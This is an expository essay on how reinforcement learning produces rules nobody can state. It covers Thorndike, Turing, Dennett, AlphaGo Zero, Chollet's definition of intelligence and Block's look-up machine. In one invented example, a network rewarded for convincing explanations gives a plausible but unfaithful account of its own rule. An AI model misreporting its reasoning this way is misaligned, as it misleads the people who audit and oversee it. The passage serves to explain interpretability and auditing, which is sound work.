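# Learning by Trial and Error, Intelligence, and Learned Rules That No One Can State

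## How trial and error produces rules that nobody wrote

Trial-and-error learning means trying actions, observing how well they turn out, and becoming more likely to repeat those that turned out well. Psychologists first studied it in animals, and in 1911 Edward Thorndike stated it as a general principle, which he named the law of effect. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Engineers later built machines on the same idea. In 1952 Claude Shannon demonstrated a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze by trying directions, while relays under the floor recorded the ones that had worked. Trial-and-error learning in machines is now called reinforcement learning, and it uses a numerical reward to change the system's later behaviour.

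Someone could in principle have lifted the floor of Shannon's maze and read the route off the relays. There is no equally easy way to read the rules learned by the systems that engineers train today. These systems play Go, write software and solve mathematical problems, often better than their makers can, yet neither the makers nor the systems can state in full the rules the systems follow.

### A single update

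Noughts and crosses is a small enough game to show the whole mechanism. Suppose a program keeps a table that lists every position it might reach, with its current estimate of the chance of winning from each. A win counts as 1, a loss or a draw as 0, and every unfinished position starts with a guess of 0.5. To choose a move, the program looks up the positions it could move to and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Occasionally it picks at random, because otherwise it would never try good moves that it had initially rated too low.

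Say the program makes a move valued at 0.5 and a win follows. The program shifts the old value part of the way towards what came next. A fixed fraction, the step size, determines how far. With a step size of 0.1, the sum is:

new value = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

A second win would raise the value to 0.595, and ten wins in a row would bring it to about 0.83. A loss after the first win would instead lower it to 0.495. A position's value also affects the values of the positions that lead to it. The next time a game passes through an earlier position and reaches the one now valued at 0.55, the earlier position's value rises from 0.5 to 0.505. After enough games, the values of opening moves reflect how games tend to end. Such a program learns to set traps for a careless opponent, although it contains no instruction about traps and does not search through future sequences of moves.

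The programmer wrote the update formula, and the program learned the values by playing games. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thinking, addressed an apparent paradox about such learning. A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, so it seems that learning could not change them. Turing answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes other, less pretentious rules "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In noughts and crosses, the update formula is one of the fixed rules, while a preference for corner squares that the program learned last week is a rule that further learning can change.

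### From a table to weights

The program's table is a look-up table, which stores a separate answer for each case and contains no general method. This works for noughts and crosses, which has a few thousand positions. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and a program could only ever visit a tiny share of them, so it has to generalise, which means performing well on cases unlike those it was trained on. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s did this by replacing the table with a neural network, and it eventually played better than the best people.

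A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and the weights together hold everything the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when a network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. This process also produces the patterns that each layer responds to, which no programmer specifies.

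An example with two weights shows how this differs from a table. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning by adding 0.2 if it holds the centre square and 0.3 if it has two in a row with the third square free. In a position with both features, the estimate is 0.5. The program goes on to win, which counts as 1, so the estimate was 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.05, and the estimate for that position becomes 0.6. The same game also raises the estimate for every other position in which the program holds the centre, and so changes thousands of estimates, including those for positions the program has never seen.

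In a large network, the same adjustment runs over millions or billions of weights at once, and nobody has chosen or named what any of them responds to. A tendency to favour the centre would be spread across a great many weights, most of which would also contribute to other habits. This process produces learned rules, meaning regular ways of turning situations into actions that a system acquired in training and that nobody wrote down. Such a rule is real even though no line of code contains it, because the system acts on it dependably and can beat an opponent by doing so.

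A program can also improve without human examples by playing games against itself. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, through a form of reinforcement learning called self-play.

### Reward and text prediction

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, get most of their early training from a process called pre-training, in which they read an enormous amount of text and learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text always contains the right answer. If the passage runs "the capital of France is Paris", training pushes the model towards "Paris" and away from everything else. This is not trial-and-error learning, because the model takes no action that could turn out well or badly.

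Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer to a problem and receives a number that reflects how good the answer was, but not which steps made it good. Whatever the model did on the way to a good score becomes more likely, including lucky mistakes. Turing had already remarked that reward alone carries very little information from teacher to pupil. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes training on human preferences from training on "verifiable" rewards, which suit mathematics and programming because a computer can check the result. For human preferences, developers usually train a second model to stand in for the people. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes one that learns to predict which texts people would prefer and then gives any new text a single score.

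Current models use both methods. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training and reinforcement learning. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can produce a long chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic similarly says that it pre-trained its Claude Fable 5.1 model on a mix of internet text, other datasets and text from other models, then trained it further to shape its behaviour, using reinforcement learning among other methods.

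Text prediction mostly teaches a model to continue text as people would have, so there is a fair chance that somebody already has words for the rules it learned. Training by reward reinforces whatever scores well, including methods that no person has used or named. Both kinds of training adjust the same weights, and nothing in the finished network is labelled to show which kind produced a given habit.

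### Four things that inspecting a rule can mean

When people ask whether anyone can inspect a learned rule, they may mean reading the weights, understanding what the weights compute, having the system state the rule, or predicting how the system will behave. A hypothetical example helps separate these meanings. Suppose engineers train a small network to press one of two buttons whenever a whole number appears on a screen. They reward it for pressing green if the number is divisible by seven and grey if it is not, and after long training it almost never makes a mistake.

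An engineer prints out all the network's weights. The printout is complete and exact, but it contains no statement about sevens. She could feed in a number and do the arithmetic by hand, but she would get only one answer at a time and learn nothing about the next. Turing thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to overlook this, because they assume that once a mind has a fact, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it".

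Without looking at any weights, a colleague could experiment on the network's internal activity and establish that it computes the remainder after division by seven. He would then understand what the network does. But if he saw a sixteen-digit number and had one second to say which button the network would press, he could only guess.

The engineers then add a text output and reward the network for explanations that visitors find convincing. After visitors have seen it press green for 7, 21 and 35, it prints that it presses green for odd numbers. This satisfies them, but the rule will mislead them the first time 14 comes up. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because a faithful explanation describes the process that really produced the behaviour. We also can't conclude that a system has learned nothing because it can't state a rule. A cyclist can stay upright without being able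 to explain how. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot put into words.

Finally, a security guard has watched the screen count up from 1 all night and noticed that green comes on every seventh press. As long as the numbers stay in order, he can predict the network perfectly by counting presses. He has seen no weights or printed sentence, and he has not thought about division.

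An audit examines how a system will behave and why, before or after people rely on it. The guard's position is the one to worry about in an audit, because a good record of prediction is comparatively easy to get but doesn't show which change in circumstances will make the predictions fail. Time is also a concern, because learning machines might act faster than people can understand and correct them, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960.

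### Turing's teacher and Turing's traffic lights

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest late in a machine's education, when the design it started from was already well tried. Turing had little practical experience to support this, having taught a few things to one machine that learned from reward and punishment signals, by a method that Turing considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Even so, the remark is a good description of developers' understanding of a trained network.

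The same paper distinguishes rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at a red traffic light and going at a green one. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, and Turing's example was "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing was answering people who argued that human beings cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every case, such as a fault that makes a traffic light show red and green at once. But a creature without a complete set of these rules might still obey laws of behaviour in every detail.

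Finding those laws from outside can be hopeless even when they certainly exist. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Turing knew the program's rule, but observers could not predict its replies. The people who run a trained network, by contrast, can often predict much of what it does without knowing its rule.

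A trained network has laws of behaviour, because its weights and the arithmetic performed on them determine what it does, apart from any randomness added deliberately. It may or may not also have something like a rule of conduct, a precept short enough for a person to understand and apply. Somebody has to investigate this separately for each network.

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists probes among the most widely used tools. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it, as both *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026)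 and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) point out.

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a network's internal activity to test whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. In the invented case, the engineers might overwrite the activity that a probe reads as "divides by seven" and see whether the network switches from green to grey.

Two questions arise about systems of this kind. One is whether skill that a system has accumulated by trial and error is part of its intelligence or only a product of it. The other is what it takes to understand or audit a strategy that nobody can put into words. Four positions bear on them:

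- Skill gained from experience is intelligence, whether or not anyone can say how it works.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, and stored skill is only what that ability leaves behind.
- Skill without words is ordinary in people, so it is no special defect in a machine.
- A rule must be statable before anyone should trust it, above all where mistakes are costly.

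## The view that skill gained from experience is intelligence

People who hold this view think a system that has become good at something through experience is, to that extent, intelligent, and they see no need to look for anything behind the skill. The evidence for the view goes back to experiments with cats that Thorndike published in 1898. He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, one at a time, with food outside. A cat could open the door by a simple act, such as pulling a loop of wire. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it caught the loop by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, 30 on its second, 90 on its third, and about 7 by its twenty-fourth.

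Thorndike cared most about the shape of that curve. If the cat had suddenly understood the loop, its times should have dropped in one step and stayed low. They fell gradually and unevenly, so he concluded that the cats had not reasoned. Each time food followed the successful movement, the cat became a little more likely to make that movement rather than the others. Someone who saw only the last trial, however, would probably have thought the cat was clever.

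### Dennett's argument that trial and selection cannot be avoided

The law of effect does not account for all learning, and few psychologists now think it does. The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett argued in a 1975 essay, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), that some version of the law must still be part of any adequate explanation of intelligence. Suppose a psychological theory says that Tom took the uptown bus because he wanted to go to a shop and believed the shop was uptown. The theory assumes that Tom can work out what to do from what he wants and believes, so it can't explain how he does it. A theory that puts an intelligent controller inside Tom's brain then has to explain the controller's intelligence. Dennett concluded that the explanation has to end in parts that do their jobs without any intelligence.

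Darwin had already explained design in living things this way, through variation without foresight and selection by survival. The law of effect describes the same process within one lifetime, with reward in place of survival.

The behaviourists, psychologists who tried to explain learning from outward behaviour alone, could not explain all learning by trial and error. People, and even monkeys, often work out what to do without having tried it. Dennett proposed that the selection of actions can happen inside the head. Some creatures might have an inner process that favours certain possible actions before they perform any of them. In a few, by luck, the process would favour actions that succeed, and those creatures would learn faster and more safely than the rest. Dennett described this advantage using Karl Popper's phrase that our hypotheses can "die in our stead".

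Dennett then argued that every kind of learning requires selection. A system that has learned has an organisation it lacked before, which must have come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the system did not learn. If the old organisation already guaranteed it, the real design work happened earlier and still needs explaining. In every other case, something arbitrary has come in from inside or outside the system. Arbitrary material improves a system only by chance unless the system can keep the good and reject the bad. So all genuine learning includes, at some level, a way to generate candidates and a way to test them. Dennett called this argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy".

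One difficulty for this view is that animals also learn by association, as Godfrey-Smith (2018) pointed out in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*. Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned that a bell came before food. An animal could learn this way even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad ones. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn by association, whereas researchers have found learning from consequences in far fewer kinds of animal. Dennett could answer that natural selection had already given the dog a useful response to food, so the trials took place long before the dog was born. This answer saves his conclusion about where intelligence ultimately comes from, but he would have to give up the claim that every episode of learning contains a trial.

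Text prediction, which involves no trial and error, raises a similar problem. Dennett's principle is worded loosely enough to include it, because he allowed chance input from outside to serve as the generator. But read that broadly, the principle covers almost any process that turns accidents into improvements, so it no longer distinguishes trial and error from other such processes.

Godfrey-Smith also described experiments that suggest how far learning from reward can go. Bees that had learned to choose the larger of two objects went on to choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looked more like the object they had learned to pick. So reward can produce a general rule in a brain of one cubic millimetre. New Caledonian crows did less well with a puzzle box that sometimes released food. Any creature that understood what caused the food to appear should have seen a shortcut.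 Two-year-old children found it, but the crows only repeated actions that had already brought them food.

Even a sound version of Dennett's argument would only show where intelligence comes from. Someone could accept it and still say that intelligence is the generating and testing, and that skill is only the result. Dennett asked whether Einstein created his insights at the moment he had them, or whether his genes and upbringing had already settled that he would have them, and he thought the answer mattered very little. People who count skill as intelligence should agree, because a solution is just as good when it comes from earlier learning. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, would say that nearly everything depends on the answer.

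### Stored skill in people

Psychologists who measure intelligence count some stored skill as part of it. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided measured ability into fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems such as completing a pattern of abstract shapes, and crystallised intelligence, which is what they have learned, such as vocabulary and practised ways of reasoning. Major intelligence tests include both. Fluid scores tend to fall from early adulthood, while vocabulary often holds up or improves into a person's sixties. A test of fluid ability alone could well rank an experienced judge below her trainees, which does not match how most people use the word "intelligent".

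However, Cattell's own theory gives some support to the opposing view. He thought people build up crystallised intelligence by investing their fluid intelligence in learning. If so, a vocabulary test might belong in an intelligence test only because it is a convenient record of how well somebody learned in the past.

Evidence from chess supports this view more strongly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. His advantage therefore came from having stored many familiar groups of pieces, not from a better general memory.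 Simon estimated that a master stores between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups.

The sample was only three players, and later studies found that masters recall even random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Recalling a position also differs from choosing a move. But the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already studied how players choose moves, and found that masters did not look much further ahead than weaker players but considered better moves from the start. Much of what looks like unusual reasoning power in a chess master seems to be stored experience.

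### From Samuel's program to AlphaGo Zero

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up features that Samuel had chosen, such as the balance of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. He tried two kinds of learning. In the first, the program saved positions and their scores in a look-up table. This helped in openings and endings but did little for the middle of the game, where positions seldom repeat. In the second, the program adjusted its weights while playing a copy of itself. It compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and changed the weights to bring the first closer to the second. Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play, a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

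Anyone could still read what Samuel's program had learned, because it was a list of named features with numbers beside them. AlphaGo Zero had no such list. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2017 in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The program began with the rules of Go, a neural network with random weights and a search procedure. Training repeated these steps:

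1. The network takes in a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, leaning towards moves that the network rates highly, moves that have done well in earlier simulations and moves that the program has hardly explored. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into its figures for every move on the way there.
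3. The program chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each option, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. It stores every position with two labels, the share of visits that each move received and the eventual winner.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. The program then uses the improved network to play more games.

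As in Samuel's program, looking ahead produces a better judgement than the initial one, and training then improves the initial judgement. According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the program played 4.9 million games in about three days of training, with roughly 0.4 seconds of thinking per move. The trained program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

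DeepMind soon extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. As with de Groot's masters, better judgement of which moves to consider made up for a much smaller search.

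### One bit per game

If reward carries as little information as Turing thought, it is hard to see how it could teach so much. He said that if a teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to learn by heart. A child who had to discover the text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Turing concluded that a teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication, such as a language for giving orders.

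AlphaGo Zero's limit is easy to calculate. Each game ends in a win or a loss, so its result carries at most one bit of information, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. It carries the full bit only when both sides are equally likely to win, which self-play roughly ensures. For a beginner who loses 99 games in 100, a result carries about 0.08 bits on average. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games therefore total at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, the size of a small photograph. The network had roughly 24 million weights, so the results supplied about one bit for every five weights.

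Search supplied the rest of the training signal. For each position, it gave the network a target covering up to 362 options: the 361 points of the board and a pass. Even a target that specified only the best move could carry log₂ 362, or about 8.5 bits. Over a game of 200 moves, that is about 1,700 bits, compared with one bit from the result. The true figure is much lower because many moves are predictable, but it is still far more than one bit.

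AlphaGo Zero calculated this extra information without a teacher, using the network's current estimates and the rules of Go, which served as its other channel. A person doing long division similarly calculates an answer that the figures already imply. Turing's limit applies to what a teacher can convey through reward alone. It does not restrict what a learner can work out for itself, which can be a great deal if the learner has the exact rules of its world.

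The program also kept searching ahead when it played. Its stored skill alone was enough for a very strong game, but it needed search to surpass the best human players. DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days and measured it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search, it reached 5,185. The network alone, playing whatever move it rated highest, reached 3,055, close to the rating of the first AlphaGo version to beat a professional.

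### Silver and Sutton's larger claim

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, came to think that reward could account for much more than games. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In one of its examples, a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep them from other squirrels, because a simple goal in a complicated world requires many abilities. Silver and his colleagues inferred that a powerful enough trial-and-error learner could acquire perception, language and social intelligence without a separate objective for each, and might amount to general intelligence.

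Critics doubted whether any observation could count against this claim. The computer scientist Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because the only evidence for it was that known solutions are consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that it largely repeats radical behaviourism. Dennett's complaint about the behaviourists also applies here. When an animal learned without any visible reward, they invented one, such as the satisfaction of a curiosity drive. A theorist who may choose the reward after seeing the ability can always find one that fits. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence than the squirrel, because its designers fixed the reward in advance, but it covers only one game.

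In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, turned the idea into a forecast. They argued that training on human data was reaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, and that AI systems would come to learn mostly from their own actions. When people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, the system can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore wanted rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material. They also expected systems to find better ways of thinking than human language, which would make learned rules even harder to put into words.

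Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. A proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, and Silver and Sutton acknowledged that earlier reinforcement learning had not moved from closed problems like these to the open-ended ones of ordinary life. They proposed letting systems observe the world in detail and learn a model that predicts what their actions will do. In Turing's terms, this would add a channel besides reward, though the system would have to learn the effects of its actions for itself, whereas AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go.

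Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue this at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, described the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a system would be a much purer test of the 2021 hypothesis than AlphaProof.

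Sutton also started a company, Oak Lab, but his reasons fit this view less well. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported Sutton's long-held opinion that run-time experience both creates and maintains intelligence. A network whose weights no longer change would keep all its skill but still lack something he thinks essential. He values experience as much as Silver does, but he emphasizes the learning much more than the skill it produces.

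### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content

In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, the economist Robin Hanson argued that minds are capable mainly because they contain a very large number of particular facts, methods and habits. He thought a clever general design adds comparatively little. If he is right, AI should improve gradually as many groups build up and share this content, and no single project is likely to leap far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into design could matter far more, so one project might get far ahead very quickly.

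Yudkowsky returned to the argument when AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017. Go players had built up their knowledge over many centuries and passed it on through teachers and books. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge, learned with a fairly simple design, and became stronger than the versions that had used human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated content matters less than Hanson had claimed.

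Hanson replied that one spectacular result, picked out from a great many AI projects, is weak evidence about AI as a whole. He had never denied that a simple general tool might do very well on a particular task. His claim was that a system able to do most of what people do would need many tools and a great deal of content.

AlphaZero gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One algorithm mastered three games, as Yudkowsky would expect, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each, and skill at Go was no help in chess. Language models cover a far wider range of tasks because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This looks more like Hanson's picture, although the models acquired that content through a general training method, and nobody had to assemble it piece by piece.

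On the narrower question of whether content makes a system capable, AlphaGo Zero is a better example for Hanson than Yudkowsky allowed. The program discarded what people knew about Go, but then accumulated its own knowledge from millions of games. Its design and learning algorithm were the same on the third day as on the first morning, when it played at random, and only its weights had changed.

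## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn, not the skill stored

People who hold this view would call AlphaGo Zero's finished network a product of intelligence, as a bridge is a product of engineering. The computer scientist François Chollet, then at Google, worked out the view in most detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that chess champions seem clever because nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it and can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it skill at chess without giving it a general ability to learn.

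Engineers can build knowledge into a program. An engineer might work out the answer to an intelligence test question and write a program that prints it. The program gets the question right, but the engineer did all the thinking, and nobody would expect the program to answer the next one.

A system's makers can also raise its skill by giving it more training data. Chollet described a table that stores a good action for each situation in its training data, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar old one. Such a table generalises only to situations close to its examples. If its makers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, every situation that comes up will be close to a stored one, and the table will play well. But the extra data doesn't let it handle situations any further from its examples than it could before. Someone who sees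 only the score can't tell this table from a system that would cope with a new game.

Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were similar in principle to his table, though he acknowledged that later methods might generalise better.

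### The definition and the formula

Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much it had to experience, and how far the task departs from what it practised. For systems that reach the same skill at the same task, this comes down to:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information in the system before training starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. The full formula, with Chollet's subscripts written in brackets, is:

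I(IS, scope) = Avg over T ∈ scope of { ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ over C ∈ Cur(T) of ( P(C) · GD(IS, T, C) ÷ (P(IS, T) + E(IS, T, C)) ) }

- I(IS, scope) is the intelligence of a system, IS, over a chosen range of tasks, the scope. T is one task, and Avg takes the average over all of them.
- θ(T) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω(T) is the value somebody places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training. Cur(T) is the set of all curricula that bring the system up to θ(T), P(C) is the probability of each, and Σ adds up the results. A system that sometimes fails to reach the required skill loses marks here.
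- GD(IS, T, C) is generalisation difficulty, P(IS, T) is priors and E(IS, T, C) is experience.

Chollet measured these last three in bits of program. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to work from. Let Sol be the shortest program that plays at the required level, and TrainSol the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations. IS₀ is the system before training. Then:

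GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) ÷ H(Sol)

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)) ÷ H(Sol)

E = Σ over t of (H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)) ÷ H(Sol)

In the last line, ISₜ is the system at training step t and dataₜ is the data it receives at that step. Chollet describes generalisation difficulty in words as the share of the solution that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which fits the name better.

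Suppose two learners start playing a video game without knowing its rules. They become equally good, one after 100 games and the other after 1,000,000. The shortest program that plays at their level is 10,000 bits long. Each learner starts with 1,000 of those bits, so both have a prior of 0.1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.5.

The fast learner takes in 90 useful new bits from every game. After 100 games that makes 9,000 bits, so its experience is 0.9 and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. Each game also offers the slow learner about 90 useful bits, but it retains hardly any of them, so the formula counts much the same information as new in every game. After a million games that makes 90 million bits, so its experience is 9,000 and its score is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 9,000), or about 0.00006. The two learners have the same skill, but the fast one counts as 9,000 times more intelligent.

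Experience here measures how much in the games is new to the learner, not how many games it plays. If the fast learner played on to a million games, its experience would stay at 0.9, because the extra games would contain nothing new to it. A longer curriculum can also lower the generalisation difficulty, which is the top of the fraction. A million games may cover nearly every situation, and then the simplest program that fits them all is already close to a full solution. If generalisation difficulty fell to 0.01 for that reason, the slow learner's score would drop by another factor of fifty.

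Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. The formula also ignores computing time, which gives an odd result for Go. A very short program could play perfect Go by trying every possible continuation, although in practice it would never finish a move. A system that starts with the rules therefore already has nearly all the information in the solution. AlphaGo Zero's millions of games hardly count as experience, and almost no generalisation difficulty remains, so AlphaGo Zero scores close to zero. That agrees with Chollet's low opinion of game-playing programs, but the score is not low because of the number of games it needed.

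### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that good behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers first write and store every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's half makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further reply, it finds one that begins with the whole conversation so far and does the same. The machine should do as well in Turing's imitation game as any person. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

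Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This is a direct objection to the view that skill counts as intelligence however it is produced. It shows much less about rules accumulated by trial and error, because Block's machine stores only answers, not rules about conversation. Nothing stored for one conversation helps it with another, whereas a learned rule covers cases that never came up in training. The argument counts against a trained system only to the extent that the system works like Block's machine, and researchers have to look inside the system to find out.

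The most common reply is that no such machine could exist. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries about one bit per letter, so the number of sensible texts roughly doubles with each added letter. A judge who types 6,000 characters in an hour could choose among some 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible inputs, and the machine needs a reply stored for each. Even at one atom per entry, a table for inputs of 270 characters would need more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

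Block answered that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. A critic who changed the definition to require that intelligent behaviour come from something smaller than an astronomical table would be accepting Block's point that the inner workings matter.

Other critics accept that the machine would be intelligent, since people call each other clever without examining each other's brains. This argument seems weaker. We rely on behaviour as evidence because we know roughly what produces it in other people, and that knowledge doesn't apply to Block's machine.

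The argument from size is more useful for real systems. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so AlphaGo Zero can't have stored a separate answer for each, just as Tesauro's program couldn't for backgammon. AlphaGo Zero might still resemble Chollet's table, which applies each stored answer to similar cases, or contain a great many narrow tricks.

Block's argument also supports Chollet less than it might seem to, because Block asked how a system produces its behaviour now, while Chollet asks how efficiently it acquired its skill. Henry Molaison's case shows the difference. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100. Block could easily call him intelligent, but Chollet could do so only if the ability to learn includes working out something new and forgetting it a few minutes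 later.

### Fluid intelligence

Molaison kept mostly fluid intelligence, which in Cattell's division is the kind that deals with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists commonly measure it with matrix problems, which the British psychologist John Raven published as a test in 1938. A typical item shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker works out how the figures change along the rows and down the columns, then picks the missing figure from several options. Solving the problem requires no vocabulary or school subject, so knowledge should make little difference to the score.

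Schooling and other experiences affect matrix test scores more than Raven hoped. The political scientist James Flynn reported in 1987 that young Dutch men's scores on a matrix test had risen by about 20 IQ points in thirty years. Genes do not change that fast, so schooling or something else in people's lives must have raised the scores, even though the test was meant to exclude such influences.

Fluid intelligence is also not quite the same as learning. Chollet's definition includes memory and learning strategies. It also adjusts for relevant practice, which a matrix test doesn't record. In 1946 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow reported that people with higher intelligence scores improved hardly any faster with practice than others. Later researchers found stronger links between intelligence and learning when the material was complex, and measures of improvement are unreliable, partly because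 able people often start with less room to improve. Even so, the evidence from people that intelligence tests measure the ability to learn is weaker than one might expect.

### The ARC tests

Chollet published a test with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have at birth or pick up very early, such as that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and how to count small numbers. Language or cultural knowledge would give some test-takers an unfair advantage, according to *ARC-AGI Series*, an overview from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. When test-takers have roughly equal prior knowledge and only a few examples to learn from, differences in their scores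 should mostly reflect differences in learning.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder, but each of its puzzles was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, as the foundation reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Computers have nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in this year's competition solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles and that four teams passed 85%.

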